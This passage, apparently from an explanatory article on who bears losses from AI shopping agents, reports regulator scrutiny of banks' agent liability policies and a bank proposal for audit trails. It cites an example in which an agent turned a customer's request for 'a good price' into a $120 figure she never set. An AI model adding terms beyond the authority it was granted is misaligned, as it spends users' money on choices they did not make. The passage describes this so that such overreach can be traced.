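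Banks have their own interest in who bears the loss. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents were unfair. But one of the six banks' proposals, reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), would help customers too. The banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment. For Ana, the first entry would be "a good price" and the second $120, so anyone reviewing the purchase could see that the agent had added the number.
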